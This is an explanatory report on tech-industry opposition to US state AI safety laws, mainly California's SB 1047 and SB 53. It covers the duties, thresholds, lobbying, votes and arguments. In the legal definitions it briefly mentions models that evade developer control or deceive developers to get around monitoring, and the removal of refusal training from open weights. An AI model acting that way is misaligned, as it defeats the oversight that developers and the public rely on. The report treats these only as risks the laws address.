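# Industry opposition to AI transparency and safety laws in the United States, from California's vetoed SB 1047 to 2026

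## What AI transparency laws ask for, and who opposes them

Since 2024, American states have tried to make companies that build artificial intelligence disclose what data they train on, how they guard against severe harm, and what happened when something went wrong. California's legislature passed SB 1047, a bill on the most capable models, in 2024, but Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it. A year later he signed a narrower bill, SB 53, and New York and Illinois have since adopted laws of their own. Technology companies, investors and trade associations fought many of these bills, mostly arguing that they would harm innovation, though some companies supported them.

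The bills fall into two types. A transparency law makes a developer disclose information without dictating how it builds its models. A safety-measure law also requires the developer to take specific steps, such as testing its models, getting outside audits or maintaining the ability to shut a model down, and it may make the developer pay for harm. Many bills mix the two.

### The duties

The simplest duty is to summarize training data. California requires anyone who develops a generative AI system (one that produces text, images or other content) to post documentation about the data used to train it. The requirement covers systems released since January 1, 2022, according to the legislature's digest in GovBuddy's *SB 53*, a copy of the 2025 law. A developer might state, for example, that it trained on public web pages and a licensed news archive, but it would not have to hand over the pages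 or the archive.

A safety framework is a developer's written account of how it assesses and limits severe risks from its models. SB 53 requires large developers to publish one covering ten topics, including how they stop outsiders or their own staff from stealing unreleased model weights, the numerical parameters that a model acquires in training. The law sets no security standard, but it requires each company to follow its own framework, with a civil penalty of up to $1 million per violation. That requirement puts SB 53 close to the border between the two types of law. A cautious company can respond by promising less, but it must do so publicly and publish a justification within 30 days of any material change.

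SB 53 also requires a shorter report with each new model. Large developers must include a summary of their assessments of "catastrophic risk". The law defines this as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or causes more than $1 billion in property damage. The incident must involve a model giving expert-level help with a weapon of mass destruction, carrying out a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or evading the control of its developer or user.

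Incident reporting covers what happens after a model's release, and sometimes before it. Under SB 53, a developer has 15 days to tell California's Office of Emergency Services about a critical safety incident, and 24 hours to tell a suitable authority if people are in imminent danger. One example is a model that deceives its developer to get around monitoring, outside any test designed to provoke this, in a way that materially raises the risk of catastrophe. The reports are exempt from California's public records law, so the state sees more than the public, which instead gets an anonymized yearly summary starting in 2027.

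Whistleblower protection gives the state another way to get the same information. A safety engineer who has signed a confidentiality agreement can still warn the state attorney general of a specific and substantial danger, because SB 53 forbids contracts that prevent such warnings. The protection covers only employees whose jobs include assessing or managing the risk of critical incidents.

Outside audits test whether a company does what it says. The clearest example is Illinois's SB 315, which Governor JB Pritzker signed on July 6, 2026. It requires the leading developers to undergo a yearly independent audit against their own published commitments, according to NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights' *Show Your Work* (2026). The requirement begins on January 1, 2028, according to the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026). California chose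 a voluntary version in September 2026 with SB 813, which creates a class of state-recognized "independent verification organizations" to assess AI systems, as Sen. Jerry McNerney's office announced.

Testing duties go further because they can delay a model's training or release. An early draft of SB 1047 would have required developers to reach a "positive safety determination" before they began training a "covered model" (one above the bill's thresholds). The California Chamber of Commerce called the bill's requirements confusing and infeasible in *CalChamber-Opposed AI Regulation Bill Passes Judiciary Committee* (2024). According to the Carnegie Endowment (2025), the bill New York's legislature passed in June 2025 would instead have barred releases that pose certain risks.

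Liability determines who pays after harm occurs. For example, a state might sue the company that trained a model after a criminal used it to black out a city. This kind of liability differs from a fine for failing to publish a document, and it drew some of the fiercest opposition to SB 1047. The two sides also disagreed about what the bill required. In *Risk-Based Regulatory Framework Permits Safe Innovation of AI* (2025), CalChamber said it made developers "guarantee that their models would never result in certain harms". Staff of the California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee said it required basic risk assessments, with a prohibition only where the risk of mass casualties or massive economic damage was unreasonable.

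### Compute thresholds

California's training-data law covers generative AI developers of all sizes. The laws about severe risk cover only developers of frontier models, the most capable general-purpose models of their time. Lawmakers mostly identify these models by a compute threshold, the amount of training computation above which a law applies.

The California bills measure the computing used to train a model in floating-point operations, or FLOPs, each a single piece of arithmetic such as one multiplication. Their threshold is 10^26 operations, a one followed by 26 zeros. Ten thousand chips, each performing a thousand trillion operations a second, would take about four months to reach it. SB 53 counts later rounds of training toward the total, and its heaviest duties apply only to developers that, together with their affiliates, had more than $500 million in revenue in the previous year.

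Laws use compute as a proxy for capability because a company can work out before training starts whether the law will apply. Critics doubt that the proxy is reliable. The R Street Institute's *Coalition Letter on California Bill SB 1047* argued that compute gets cheaper quickly, so a competitor could train a model six months later and escape regulation. That argument applies to a threshold in dollars, which SB 1047 had alongside its threshold in computing operations. If a law counts only operations, cheaper compute brings more companies under it.

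A better objection to relying on the count alone is that a model below the threshold may still be dangerous. California's legislature acknowledged in SB 53 that models from smaller companies, or models behind the frontier, may one day pose catastrophic risks and need further legislation. Starting in 2027, the state's Department of Technology must recommend each year whether to update the law's definitions.

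### The industry

"Data-intensive industry" is a more accurate name for the opponents of these laws than "Big Tech." It covers companies whose products depend on collecting, holding or training on very large amounts of data, as well as their investors and trade associations, and these opponents have different things to lose.

The duties fall directly on AI developers such as OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta. How much a duty burdens them depends on what they already do. The major developers were publishing safety frameworks before any state required it, so for them a law like SB 53 mainly adds enforcement, and it holds rivals that publish less to the same requirements. The bigger difference is between developers that release open-weight models and those that run their models only on their own computers. Anyone can download, run and modify the trained parameters of an open-weight model, such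 as Meta's Llama models. Once others have copies, the developer cannot shut them down or see how people use them, so a shutdown rule or liability for misuse burdens that developer far more.

The large platforms overlap with this group but have other interests. Amazon, Google and Microsoft rent out the computers that other companies use to train models, and one of CalChamber's main complaints about SB 1047 was its rules for cloud computing.

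Venture capital firms such as Andreessen Horowitz hold stakes in many young companies, few of which train models with anywhere near 10^26 operations. But a venture fund makes its money from the handful of investments that become enormous, so it has reason to care about burdens that are years away. Start-up founders have a more immediate worry. Most of them build products on somebody else's model, often an open-weight one that they can adapt cheaply. Even a law that never applies to them could hurt them if it leads their supplier to stop releasing weights. *A statement in opposition to California SB 1047* came from this part of the industry, through the AI Alliance, a community of developers and adopters committed to open innovation.

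Trade associations write many of the letters. Four of them recur:

- The California Chamber of Commerce, or CalChamber, represents businesses of every kind, and it led a coalition of business groups against SB 1047.
- TechNet calls itself the voice of the innovation economy and counts venture capital and finance among its members' fields. Amazon, Apple, Google and Meta belonged to it in January 2022, according to a dossier by a campaign group, the Tech Oversight Project's *Big Tech opposition to KOSA* (2024).
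- The Chamber of Progress describes itself as center-left. A former head of Google's policy team, Adam Kovacevich, launched it in 2021 with Amazon, Google, Facebook and Uber among the first partners, as Axios' *Google alum launches new progressive tech coalition* (2021) reported.
- The Computer and Communications Industry Association, or CCIA, is more than 50 years old. Its members include Amazon, Apple, Google, Meta and Intel, by the list in an encyclopedia entry, *Computer & Communications Industry Association*.

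The same few companies appear repeatedly in these lists, so counting the organizations against a bill overstates the number of independent opponents. Individual members may also disagree with their association's position. The Chamber of Progress, for example, says in its National Law Review profile that its corporate partners have no vote or veto over its positions.

Industry positions on SB 53 ranged from opposition to support. The Chamber of Progress opposed it. CalChamber, CCIA and TechNet were "oppose unless amended", meaning changes could end their opposition, and Anthropic supported the bill, according to a later analysis by the California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee. KQED's *Newsom Signs California AI Transparency Bill Tailored to Meet Tech Industry Tastes* reported that Meta, a member of CCIA, called the law "a positive step" after Newsom signed it.

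Some critics also suspect that regulation favors the largest firms. Economists use the term regulatory capture when rules come to serve the companies they regulate, for example by burdening smaller rivals. Chamber of Progress, an association whose founding partners include Amazon and Google, argued in *SB 1047 Pushes Tech Innovation out of CA* that the bill would give the biggest companies an unfair advantage over start-ups. The complaint is slightly odd coming from a group with those partners, but it could still be right.

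### Why states act, and how California passes a law

The United States has no comprehensive federal AI law. Congress has passed narrower statutes, such as a 2025 law against intimate deepfakes, and its members had introduced dozens of AI bills by September 2026, according to Bullis (2026) in *Congress wrestles with AI development. Here are five bills to watch*. Meanwhile, virtually every state saw an AI bill in 2025, according to CCIA's *State Legislation*. The Future of Privacy Forum's *California’s SB 53* reports that Newsom cited "the absence of a comprehensive federal framework" when he signed SB 53. President Donald Trump has tried to discourage state legislation, including through an executive order in December 2025. Six months after the order, states were introducing more AI bills than the year before, according to ABC News' *Trump tried to block state AI regulations* (2026).

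The frontier-model laws of a few large states can also become the rules for the whole country, because developers offer the same models nationwide. Lawyers at Davis Wright Tremaine think that California, New York and Illinois have already created a de facto national standard. This makes it worthwhile to run a national lobbying campaign over a California bill.

A member of either the 40-seat Senate or the 80-seat Assembly can introduce a bill in California. A policy committee then hears supporters and opponents and can amend the text. A bill that would cost the state money also goes to an appropriations committee, which can hold it in a "suspense file" and keep it from reaching a floor vote. An ordinary bill then needs 21 votes in the Senate or 41 in the Assembly, and the other house repeats the process. The first house must agree to any changes the second makes. Every stage gives opponents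 a chance to weaken a bill they cannot stop. GovBuddy lists 47 recorded actions for SB 53.

The governor can then sign the bill, veto it, or let it become law without a signature. He normally has 12 days to decide, according to the California State Capitol Museum's *Life Cycle of a Bill*, but 30 at the end of the session, when hundreds of bills arrive at once. The legislature has 60 days to override a veto and needs two-thirds of each house, or 27 senators and 54 Assembly members. Overrides are "extremely rare", according to the California Budget & Policy Center's *How California Policies Are Made*, so opponents who lose in both houses can still stop a bill by persuading the governor to veto it.

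### Five recurring objections

The industry's case varies from bill to bill, but five objections keep coming back.

1. Compliance costs too much: the signatories of a letter announced in Chamber of Progress' *Tech Coalition Urges Newsom to Veto AI Bill* warned of "burdensome compliance costs" and of uncertainty about which models the law would cover.
2. Liability deters open-weight release, because a developer that may have to answer for what strangers do with its model will stop letting them download it.
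3. Companies will leave, or build elsewhere, and a coalition letter published by CCIA (2024) warned that SB 1047 threatened California's position as home to the world's leading AI companies.
4. Differing state laws cost companies more than one national rule would, which is the patchwork argument and a theme of the U.S. Chamber of Commerce in its letter to Newsom about SB 1047.
5. Forced disclosure gives away trade secrets or compels a company to speak against its will, and Elon Musk's company xAI made both claims when it sued over California's training-data law.

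## What California's SB 1047 would have required

Senator Scott Wiener, a San Francisco Democrat, introduced SB 1047 on February 7, 2024, and legislators rewrote it repeatedly before it reached Governor Newsom. Some later arguments about the bill fit an early draft better than the version both houses passed at the end of August. That version, the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 1047* (2024), would primarily have required safety measures, with added transparency duties. It would have barred developers from releasing any model that posed an unreasonable risk of catastrophe.

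### Which models counted

The bill would have imposed duties on developers only for "covered models". Until 2027, a new model would have been covered if its training used more than 10^26 operations and that computing cost more than $100 million. Developers would have calculated the cost from average cloud prices at the start of training, even if they owned their chips, and would have excluded salaries and data. From 2027, California's Government Operations Agency would have set the operations threshold each year. It could not have changed the $100 million threshold, which would have been adjusted only for inflation.

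The bill had a separate rule for fine-tuning, which means training an existing model further on additional data, usually to suit it to a particular job. A company that fine-tuned a covered model became a developer in its own right only if it used at least 3 × 10^25 operations and spent more than $10 million on that computing. Both conditions had to hold, and the worked example below shows why that matters.

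### The harms

Everything in the bill aimed at "critical harm", which came in four kinds:

1. Someone creates or uses a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon in a way that causes mass casualties.
2. A model carries out cyberattacks on critical infrastructure, or gives precise instructions for them, and they cause mass casualties or at least $500 million of damage.
3. A model acting with limited human oversight does something that would be a crime if a person did it with intent, recklessness or gross negligence, and the result is mass casualties or at least $500 million of damage.
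4. A model causes some other grave harm to public safety of comparable severity.

The bill never defined "mass casualties", and its fourth kind of critical harm was a catch-all. Its exclusions were more precise. A developer would not have been responsible for harm from information that an ordinary person could reasonably find elsewhere. In *SB 1047 August 15 Author Amendments Overview*, Nathan Calvin wrote that this exclusion would not cover a model that pieced together obscure virology papers into a usable bioweapon, because an ordinary person could not do that. Calvin was a lawyer at the Center for AI Safety Action Fund, one of the three advocacy groups that sponsored the bill. The developer also would not have been responsible if its model had made no material difference to what the wrongdoer could do.

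### What a developer had to do

The first duties applied before training began. The developer had to secure the model against theft and misuse, including by attackers with serious expertise and resources. It also had to be able to promptly carry out a "full shutdown", which meant stopping the training run, the model and any derivatives (copies and modified versions) that the developer controlled. The rule did not cover copies that other people had downloaded. Staff of the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection had already tried to reassure open-source developers on this point in June, writing in *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Models Act* (2024) that downloaded models "will not contain an immutable kill switch".

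SB 1047's central document was the safety and security protocol, the bill's term for a safety framework. In it, a developer would have had to describe its protections, its testing procedure and the conditions under which it would shut a model down, in enough detail for an outsider to check whether the company had followed the protocol. The developer would also have had to follow the protocol as written, put senior staff in charge of it, review it every year and publish a copy. The developer could have redacted trade secrets, confidential information and anything dangerous to the public, but the attorney general could have asked for the full version.

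Before releasing a model, the developer would also have had to assess whether it could cause a critical harm, keep test records detailed enough for someone else to repeat the tests, and put safeguards in place. It could not have released the model if an unreasonable risk of critical harm remained. The same rules would have applied to a company that used the model internally for anything beyond training, evaluation or legal compliance. A laboratory would therefore have had to complete these steps before using an unreleased model to write its own software.

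Most of these duties were based on "reasonable care", the standard that courts already apply in negligence cases. It requires a company to take the precautions that a reasonable person would take in its position. Courts could have considered the quality of the developer's protocol, how faithfully the developer followed it, and how it compared with those of developers of similarly powerful models. A company that did not improve its protocol while its rivals improved theirs would have been in a weaker position each year. The ban on dangerous releases was stricter in form, since it depended on the risk itself and not on the developer's effort, but it too covered only unreasonable risk. The text does not support CalChamber's later claim that developers had to "guarantee" their models would never cause certain harms.

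Open-weight developers had a more legitimate worry, because they would still have owed reasonable care over many modified versions of models they no longer controlled. Only a court could have settled how much care was reasonable for them.

After release, the paperwork continued:

- From January 1, 2026, an independent auditor had to check the developer's compliance every year, and the developer had to publish a redacted copy of the report.
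- The chief technology officer, or someone more senior, had to sign a yearly statement of compliance for the attorney general. It had to include an assessment of the risk that the protocol might fail even if everyone followed it.
- The developer had 72 hours to report a safety incident, such as the theft of model weights or a model acting on its own, if the incident demonstrably raised the risk of a critical harm.

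SB 1047 would have barred developers from retaliating against employees who took concerns to the attorney general or the state labor commissioner. Reasonable cause to believe that a model posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm would have been enough, even if the model fell below the bill's thresholds and the employer had broken no law. The protection would have extended to contractors and unpaid advisers who worked on these risks. Developers would also have had to run an anonymous internal reporting channel and give each person who reported a concern an update at least once a month.

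The bill would also have required cloud companies operating very large computing clusters to identify any customer who used enough computing to train a covered model, ask whether the customer meant to train one, and be able to cut the customer off. It set the threshold for such a cluster at 10^20 operations per second. At full theoretical speed, a cluster of that size would take about twelve days to perform 10^26 operations.

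### What the attorney general could do

Only the attorney general could sue under the bill's general enforcement section, although employees could go to court over retaliation. A developer's first violation could bring a civil penalty of up to 10 percent of the cost of the computing used to train the model, and any later violation up to 30 percent. These penalties applied only to violations from 2026 onward that caused death, injury, property damage or theft, or posed an imminent threat to public safety. A developer that failed to publish its protocol would not have faced them unless the failure had one of those consequences.

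The attorney general could still have sought an injunction, a court order to do something or stop doing it, before anyone was hurt. The state could also have sought damages, including punitive damages. After a $500 million disaster, the damages would probably have been much larger than the penalty. The bill would also have voided any clause in a developer's terms of service that shifted its liability to customers.

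### A worked example

In a hypothetical case, a laboratory spends $150 million on computing to train a new model, a start-up spends $2 million fine-tuning that model, and a larger firm spends $12 million fine-tuning it. The example assumes that a dollar buys 10^18 operations, so 10^26 operations cost $100 million.

| Company | Operations | Position under the bill | Maximum first penalty | Maximum for each later violation |
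|---|---|---|---|---|
| Laboratory, $150 million | 1.5 × 10^26 | Developer, with all the duties above | $15 million | $45 million |
| Start-up, $2 million | 2 × 10^24 | No developer duties | None | None |
| Firm, $12 million | 1.2 × 10^25 | No developer duties | None | None |
| The same firm, if computing costs a third as much | 3.6 × 10^25 | Developer, with all the duties above | $1.2 million | $3.6 million |

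The firm that spends $12 million on fine-tuning would not have counted as a developer, although a summary that mentioned only the bill's $10 million threshold would suggest that it did. Its money buys less than half of the 3 × 10^25 operations that the bill also required. At this price, a company would have had to spend $30 million on fine-tuning before it had any duties under the bill. The $10 million threshold would have protected companies only later, once computing became cheaper or if the state lowered the operations count.

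If the firm became a developer, its penalty would depend on how a court read the formula. The table includes only the $12 million fine-tuning cost, because the bill treated fine-tuning as the initial training of the new model. If a court added the laboratory's original $150 million, the penalty for a first violation would be $16.2 million.

The laboratory would also have owed reasonable care over the firm's version, which counted as a "covered model derivative". It is less clear whether the start-up's version counted. Read literally, the definition covered fine-tuned copies only if the fine-tuning cost more than $10 million, which excluded the cheap modifications that people make most often. This was probably a drafting mistake. The exclusion would not have helped the laboratory much, because its testing procedure had to consider later modifications and the state could still have argued that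 the original model made the harm possible. Ordinary negligence law would have continued to apply to all three companies.

### The Board of Frontier Models and CalCompute

The bill would have required the existing Government Operations Agency to update the operations thresholds, write binding rules for auditors and issue guidance on preventing critical harm. A new nine-member Board of Frontier Models would have had to approve all three before they took effect. The governor would have appointed five members, from the open-source community, the AI industry, weapons science, AI safety and infrastructure security. Legislative leaders would have chosen the other four, two of them academics. No member could have had a financial interest in a company the board regulated, which might have made the industry seat hard to fill.

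Under SB 1047, a 14-member consortium would have written a plan for CalCompute, a publicly owned cloud computing cluster for people who could not afford large computers. The plan, due by January 1, 2026, would have covered costs and who could use the machines. The cluster was to have staff to run it and train its users, and the University of California was to house it if possible. The bill would not have built the cluster, and even the plan depended on the legislature first putting money in the budget.

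### What changed before the final vote, and who asked

The bill changed most on August 15, when it left the Assembly Appropriations Committee. Many companies and associations had objected to the earlier text. Anthropic (2024) made the most detailed public request for changes in a July 23 letter to the committee's chair, Buffy Wicks. The company said it would not support the bill as written. It argued that the state should not enforce safety standards before any harm occurred, because nobody yet knew which precautions worked. It wanted the state to hold developers responsible after a catastrophe if a weak safety protocol had contributed to it.

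The letter defended that liability by arguing that a court would not blame a laptop maker for a terrorist's plans, because the maker has no realistic way to prevent them, whereas the developer of an AI model can train it to refuse. The argument is weaker for open-weight models, since people who download the weights can train the model to stop refusing.

| Provision | Earlier drafts | Final text | Who asked |
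|---|---|---|---|
| Perjury | Developers certified compliance under penalty of perjury | Signed statements of compliance, with no new criminal liability | Anthropic |
| Regulator | A new Frontier Model Division | No division; the Government Operations Agency took over its main jobs | Anthropic |
| Standard of safety | "Reasonable assurance" that a model posed no unreasonable risk | "Reasonable care", with factors for judging it | Anthropic criticized the old standard and proposed protocol quality as a factor |
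| Suing before harm | Penalties possible without any harm | Penalties only for harm or an imminent threat; injunctions still possible earlier | Anthropic, which wanted a narrower power |
| Fine-tuning | 3 × 10^25 operations, with no dollar minimum | The same count, and more than $10 million | Anthropic proposed $10 million or a tenth of the original model's cost, whichever was greater |
| Choice of tests | Specified before training | Recorded before release | Anthropic |
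| Prices | Developers and cloud companies had to publish uniform prices | Dropped | Anthropic; start-ups and larger companies, according to Calvin |
| Board | Five members | Nine members | The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection had sought more work on its structure |
| CalCompute | Department of Technology | University of California, if possible | The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection |

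The change from "assurance" to "care" shifted the standard from a developer's results to its conduct. A bad outcome would itself have been evidence that a developer had failed to provide assurance, whereas a developer that had taken care could have defended itself even after a disaster.

Some amendments made the bill tougher. The June version required developers to send their protocols only to the state, but the final text made them publish redacted copies, as Anthropic had suggested. Audits would start in 2026 instead of 2028. In June the Assembly privacy committee also removed a "limited duty exemption", which would have exempted developers from most of the duties if they could rule out dangerous capabilities. The penalties, however, were weakened, because they were now based on the cost of computing alone rather than the whole cost of developing a model, apart from labor.

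The amended bill kept several provisions that Anthropic had wanted changed, including the catch-all category of harm, the identity checks on cloud customers and the broad whistleblower protection. It also kept the 72-hour limit for reporting incidents. Anthropic had asked for 15 days, the period that SB 53 adopted a year later.

On August 21 Anthropic (2024) wrote to Newsom that the new version was about halfway between the original bill and its own proposal. It said the bill's benefits "likely outweigh its costs", though it was "not certain of this". Its main remaining concern was that the state could act before any harm occurred, through injunctions and through audits against a standard as open to interpretation as reasonable care. Calvin responded that California courts grant injunctions only against wrongful acts that threaten irreparable injury. That limit makes a court order over a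 late form unlikely. It would have been less reassuring to a company about to release a model that the attorney general considered dangerous, but the bill was in large part meant to stop such releases.

### The votes

A Senate committee approved SB 1047 by 5 to 0 on May 16, with two Republicans not voting, according to Open States' *Vote on SB 1047* (2024). The full Senate passed it 32 to 1 on May 21. The Assembly's privacy committee approved it 8 to 0 on June 18, and Open States lists three Republicans as not voting. The bill cleared its next committee on July 2 and the Appropriations Committee on August 15, according to LegiPlex's *California Senate Bill SB1047*.

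The Assembly passed the amended bill on August 28, by an official count of 48 to 16. At the time, Ghaffary (2024), reporting for Bloomberg, gave the count as 41 to 9, just enough votes to pass, while Senator Scott Wiener's office gave 49 to 15 in *Senator Wiener’s Landmark AI Bill Passes Assembly*. The counts most likely differ because Assembly members can add or change their votes after the roll call, provided the outcome stays the same.

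The Senate agreed to the Assembly's changes on August 29 by an official vote of 30 to 9. *Senator Wiener's Landmark AI Bill Heads to the Governor*, from the senator's office, is also one vote off here, listing the count as 29 to 9. Thirty votes were enough to override a veto in the Senate, but the Assembly's 48 were six short. Opposition in the Senate grew from one vote in May to nine in August, after amendments that had given the bill's critics much of what they wanted.

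## The campaign against SB 1047

Opposition to SB 1047 grew through the summer of 2024, even as Senator Scott Wiener, the bill's author, softened it. Google, Meta and OpenAI wrote against it, as did venture capital firms, start-up founders, trade associations and eight California Democrats in Congress. Several of their objections were well grounded in the bill's text, but the most frightening ones were either wrong from the start or true only of a draft that Wiener later changed.

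### The technology companies

Meta objected early. In June its deputy chief privacy officer, Rob Sherman, accused Wiener of "creating a mandate to meet standards that don't exist", according to the Washington Examiner's *Meta steps up criticism of California Democrats trying to regulate AI*. The criticism had some merit, since nobody had agreed on a test for whether a model could help someone make a biological weapon, and a developer could not be sure that it had tested enough. Meta also had a more particular interest because it gave away the weights of its Llama models, which people had downloaded more than 300 million times. Sherman argued that the bill would discourage such releases.

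Google told lawmakers that the bill would make California "one of the world's least favorable jurisdictions for AI development and deployment", according to The Markup's *Why Silicon Valley Is Trying So Hard to Kill This AI Bill* (2024). Microsoft also sent a long letter, but one of its lobbyists told Lovely that the company was officially neutral and preferred a national law. Lovely's magazine article, *California's AI Safety Bill Is a Mask-Off Moment for the Industry* (2024), strongly favors the bill.

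The Markup noted that the three companies said little about the bill's whistleblower protections. Those protections were a large part of why the bill appealed to Daniel Kokotajlo, who had quit OpenAI that year and accused it of recklessness. He said Microsoft had deployed an OpenAI model to a few thousand users in India in 2022 without approval, and that a law like SB 1047 would have prevented this or led an employee to report it promptly.

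OpenAI took no public position until August 21, when it sent Wiener a letter with "OPPOSE" in the subject line (OpenAI, 2024). The letter's main argument was that the federal government, not California, should regulate frontier models. It also warned that engineers and entrepreneurs would leave the state. A table in *Comparative Global AI Regulation* (Chun, Schroeder de Witt and Elkins, 2024) mistakenly lists OpenAI as a supporter of the bill.

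Wiener replied that OpenAI "doesn't criticise a single provision of the bill", according to Silicon Republic's *OpenAI says California AI safety bill will slow innovation* (2024). He was nearly right, because OpenAI objected to state officials enforcing safety protocols on weapons risks but never called any particular test or precaution unreasonable.

### Investors and founders

Andreessen Horowitz (a16z) ran the most visible campaign. According to Transformer's *Tech companies are trying to kill California's AI regulation bill*, the firm set up a website, stopsb1047.com, where it claimed that the bill would "let China take the lead on AI development" and gave Californians a form letter to send to their representatives. Its partners also wrote opinion articles and talked about the bill on podcasts. Martin Casado was one of the most forceful. Brice (2024) reports in *A16z's Martin Casado says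 he doesn't want to drive the AI regulation conversation anymore* that by December he was tired of venture capitalists leading the conversation about regulation.

More than 130 start-up founders signed a letter organized by Y Combinator, an accelerator that funds and trains very young companies. The founders argued that the people who misuse a model should be responsible, not the companies that built it, according to Silicon Republic's *Y Combinator rallies start-ups against California's AI safety bill*.

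Wiener answered both firms on July 1 in *Response to inaccurate, inflammatory statements by Y Combinator & a16z* (2024), saying he had repeatedly asked them for detailed amendments and received none. Andreessen Horowitz (2024) replied a month later with seven objections but no replacement wording. Anthropic had requested changes ten days before that reply, and many of them ended up in the bill.

In its letter, a16z also argued that the bill was unconstitutional under the Commerce Clause, which courts read as limiting how far a state can burden interstate trade when the local benefit is small. The firm called the bill's benefit "essentially nil" because making bioweapons and launching large cyberattacks are already crimes. This overlooks the bill's purpose, which was to make developers take precautions before anyone committed such a crime.

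The firm's second constitutional argument was that because the bill required no connection to California, courts would presume that it did not apply outside the state, and developers could escape it by moving. If so, the bill would have burdened other states' commerce much less, and the firm's first argument is much weaker. Wiener maintained that the bill covered any developer doing business in California, wherever it had its headquarters.

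### The trade associations

CalChamber led a coalition of 14 organizations that asked Governor Newsom for a veto on September 6. The coalition included the National Venture Capital Association, TechNet and the California Land Title Association. In their letter, which CCIA published, the organizations compared AI developers under the bill to engine makers who had to guarantee that nobody would build a dangerous car around their engine and were "automatically liable" if somebody did.

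The comparison does not fit the final text, which required reasonable care, not a guarantee. The coalition also complained that "critical harms" included automated phishing campaigns, but a campaign could have counted only if it led to mass casualties, at least $500 million in damage or comparably grave harm.

Many of the organizations signed more than one letter. The National Venture Capital Association had already written separately to the Assembly Appropriations Committee, and the Silicon Valley Leadership Group signed both the CalChamber letter and the one that Chamber of Progress announced on August 28. NetChoice, another technology trade association, signed the Chamber of Progress letter and also published its own joint letter, in which NetChoice (2024) and its co-signers wrote that the bill "regulates model development instead of misuse".

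The associations' most serious argument, which no amendment could have answered, was that the law should punish the person who uses a model to attack a power grid. The bill's supporters thought that punishment would come too late if the attack killed thousands of people, and that only the developer could act in time.

### The members of Congress

Representative Zoe Lofgren, whose district covers much of Silicon Valley, was the senior Democrat on the House science committee. In an August 7 letter to Wiener (House Science Committee Democrats, 2024), she wrote that the science of AI safety was "still in its infancy" and that the bill made developers liable on the basis of guidance that nobody had written yet. She also thought it neglected proven harms, such as discrimination and deepfakes, in favor of hypothetical ones, but she supported the whistleblower protections and CalCompute, the proposed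 public computing cluster.

Lofgren's point that the science is immature is hard to dismiss, although it is also a reason to be cautious about releasing the models. Her point about neglected harms is weaker, because California lawmakers had proposed dozens of other AI bills that year.

The Assembly Appropriations Committee approved the bill with its largest amendments on August 15. The same day, Lofgren and seven other California Democrats urged Newsom to veto it. She and Representative Anna Eshoo restated their opposition in a letter to the Assembly speaker four days later. Fortune (2024) reported that Nancy Pelosi, the former House speaker, called the bill "well-intentioned but ill informed".

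Sunny Gandhi of Encode Justice, a youth group that co-sponsored the bill, wrote in *Setting the Record Straight* that he was surprised members of a gridlocked Congress would obstruct a state that was trying to act.

The letters allowed companies to cite Democrats when appealing to a Democratic governor. OpenAI cited Lofgren and Pelosi, the U.S. Chamber of Commerce cited Lofgren and Representative Ro Khanna, and CalChamber ended its veto request with Pelosi's phrase. Some of these politicians had interests of their own, though that doesn't make their arguments wrong. Lofgren had accepted hundreds of thousands of dollars from large technology companies and venture capital, and her daughter worked on Google's legal team, according to Lovely. Wiener was interested in Pelosi's seat and could have ended up running against her daughter.

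### The academic critics

Fei-Fei Li, a Stanford computer scientist, was probably the most influential academic opponent. In a *Fortune* opinion article, Li (2024) argued that the bill would hurt small developers and universities. CalChamber used the article in its own campaign. According to CalChamber (2024), Li warned that programmers would hesitate to build on a model if someone might later delete it, and that restrictions on open-source development would be a "death knell" for academic AI.

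Li had close industry ties. She had been chief AI scientist at Google Cloud, and her start-up, World Labs, had raised $230 million, according to Fortune (2024). Lovely pointed out that her article did not mention that Andreessen Horowitz had backed the company. The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus replied in *Dear Fei-Fei* that her account did not match his understanding of the bill and that she offered too little as an alternative.

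The other well-known critics had ties too:

- Yann LeCun, a pioneer of modern AI, was Meta's chief AI scientist. He warned that without open-source AI, start-ups "will just die".
- Andrew Ng, a Stanford computer scientist, ran an AI investment fund and sat on Amazon's board. He wanted narrower laws, for example against deepfake pornography.
- Ion Stoica, a professor at Berkeley, had co-founded the AI company Databricks. He predicted that if the bill passed, foreign open models, probably Chinese, would overtake American ones within a year.

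Stoica's prediction is unusual because events have partly tested it. Newsom vetoed the bill, and Chinese developers still led in open-weight models by late 2025, although their lead might have been wider had he signed it.

Researchers at the University of California and Caltech also wrote open letters against the bill. These letters are the best evidence that some academics opposed SB 1047 without company backing, though individual signers may have had outside interests.

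### The supporters

Not everyone in the industry opposed the bill. Anthropic first asked for amendments and then judged that the benefits likely outweighed the costs. Two weeks later, TechNet, a trade association whose members included Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, was asking for a veto.

Elon Musk, the founder of xAI, endorsed the bill in late August (Hetzner, 2024, *Elon Musk backs California's AI safety bill, citing risk to the public*). On September 9, at least 113 current and former employees of OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic, Meta and xAI signed a letter in support. They were a small fraction of those companies' staff, but some were publicly contradicting their employers.

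Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, who shared computing's Turing Award with LeCun, disagreed with him and supported SB 1047. In a 2024 letter with Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley, and Lawrence Lessig, a law professor at Harvard, they called it "the bare minimum for effective regulation" (*Letter to CA state leadership from Professors Bengio, Hinton, Lessig, & Russell*). The actors' union SAG-AFTRA, the National Organization for Women and the editorial board of the *Los Angeles Times* also backed the bill.

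Wiener's favorite argument was that the largest laboratories had already promised the White House to test their models, and that a law would hold them to it if their leadership changed or competition grew fiercer. But a company can revise a promise as the science improves, and a law would turn that promise into a duty that a court might interpret years later.

### Could founders have gone to prison?

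Y Combinator's letter claimed that developers might "go to jail" simply for failing to foresee how people would misuse their software. That was false of every version of the bill. Drafts before August 15 required developers to certify their compliance under penalty of perjury, but perjury means deliberately lying under oath. Wiener compared the certificate to a driver's license application, on which an honest mistake is not a crime.

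Andreessen Horowitz made a more careful version of the claim. It granted that perjury requires purposeful conduct, but argued that company officers would have to swear to inherently vague judgments, such as the "magnitude" of the harm a model might cause. Officers might fear prosecution for leaving out a remote danger, the firm said, so their lawyers would tell them to list every imaginable risk, which would make the certificates less informative.

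This was a fair worry about the earlier draft, but the August amendments removed the perjury clause. The CalChamber coalition acknowledged the change in September but described it as "at the edges of the bill".

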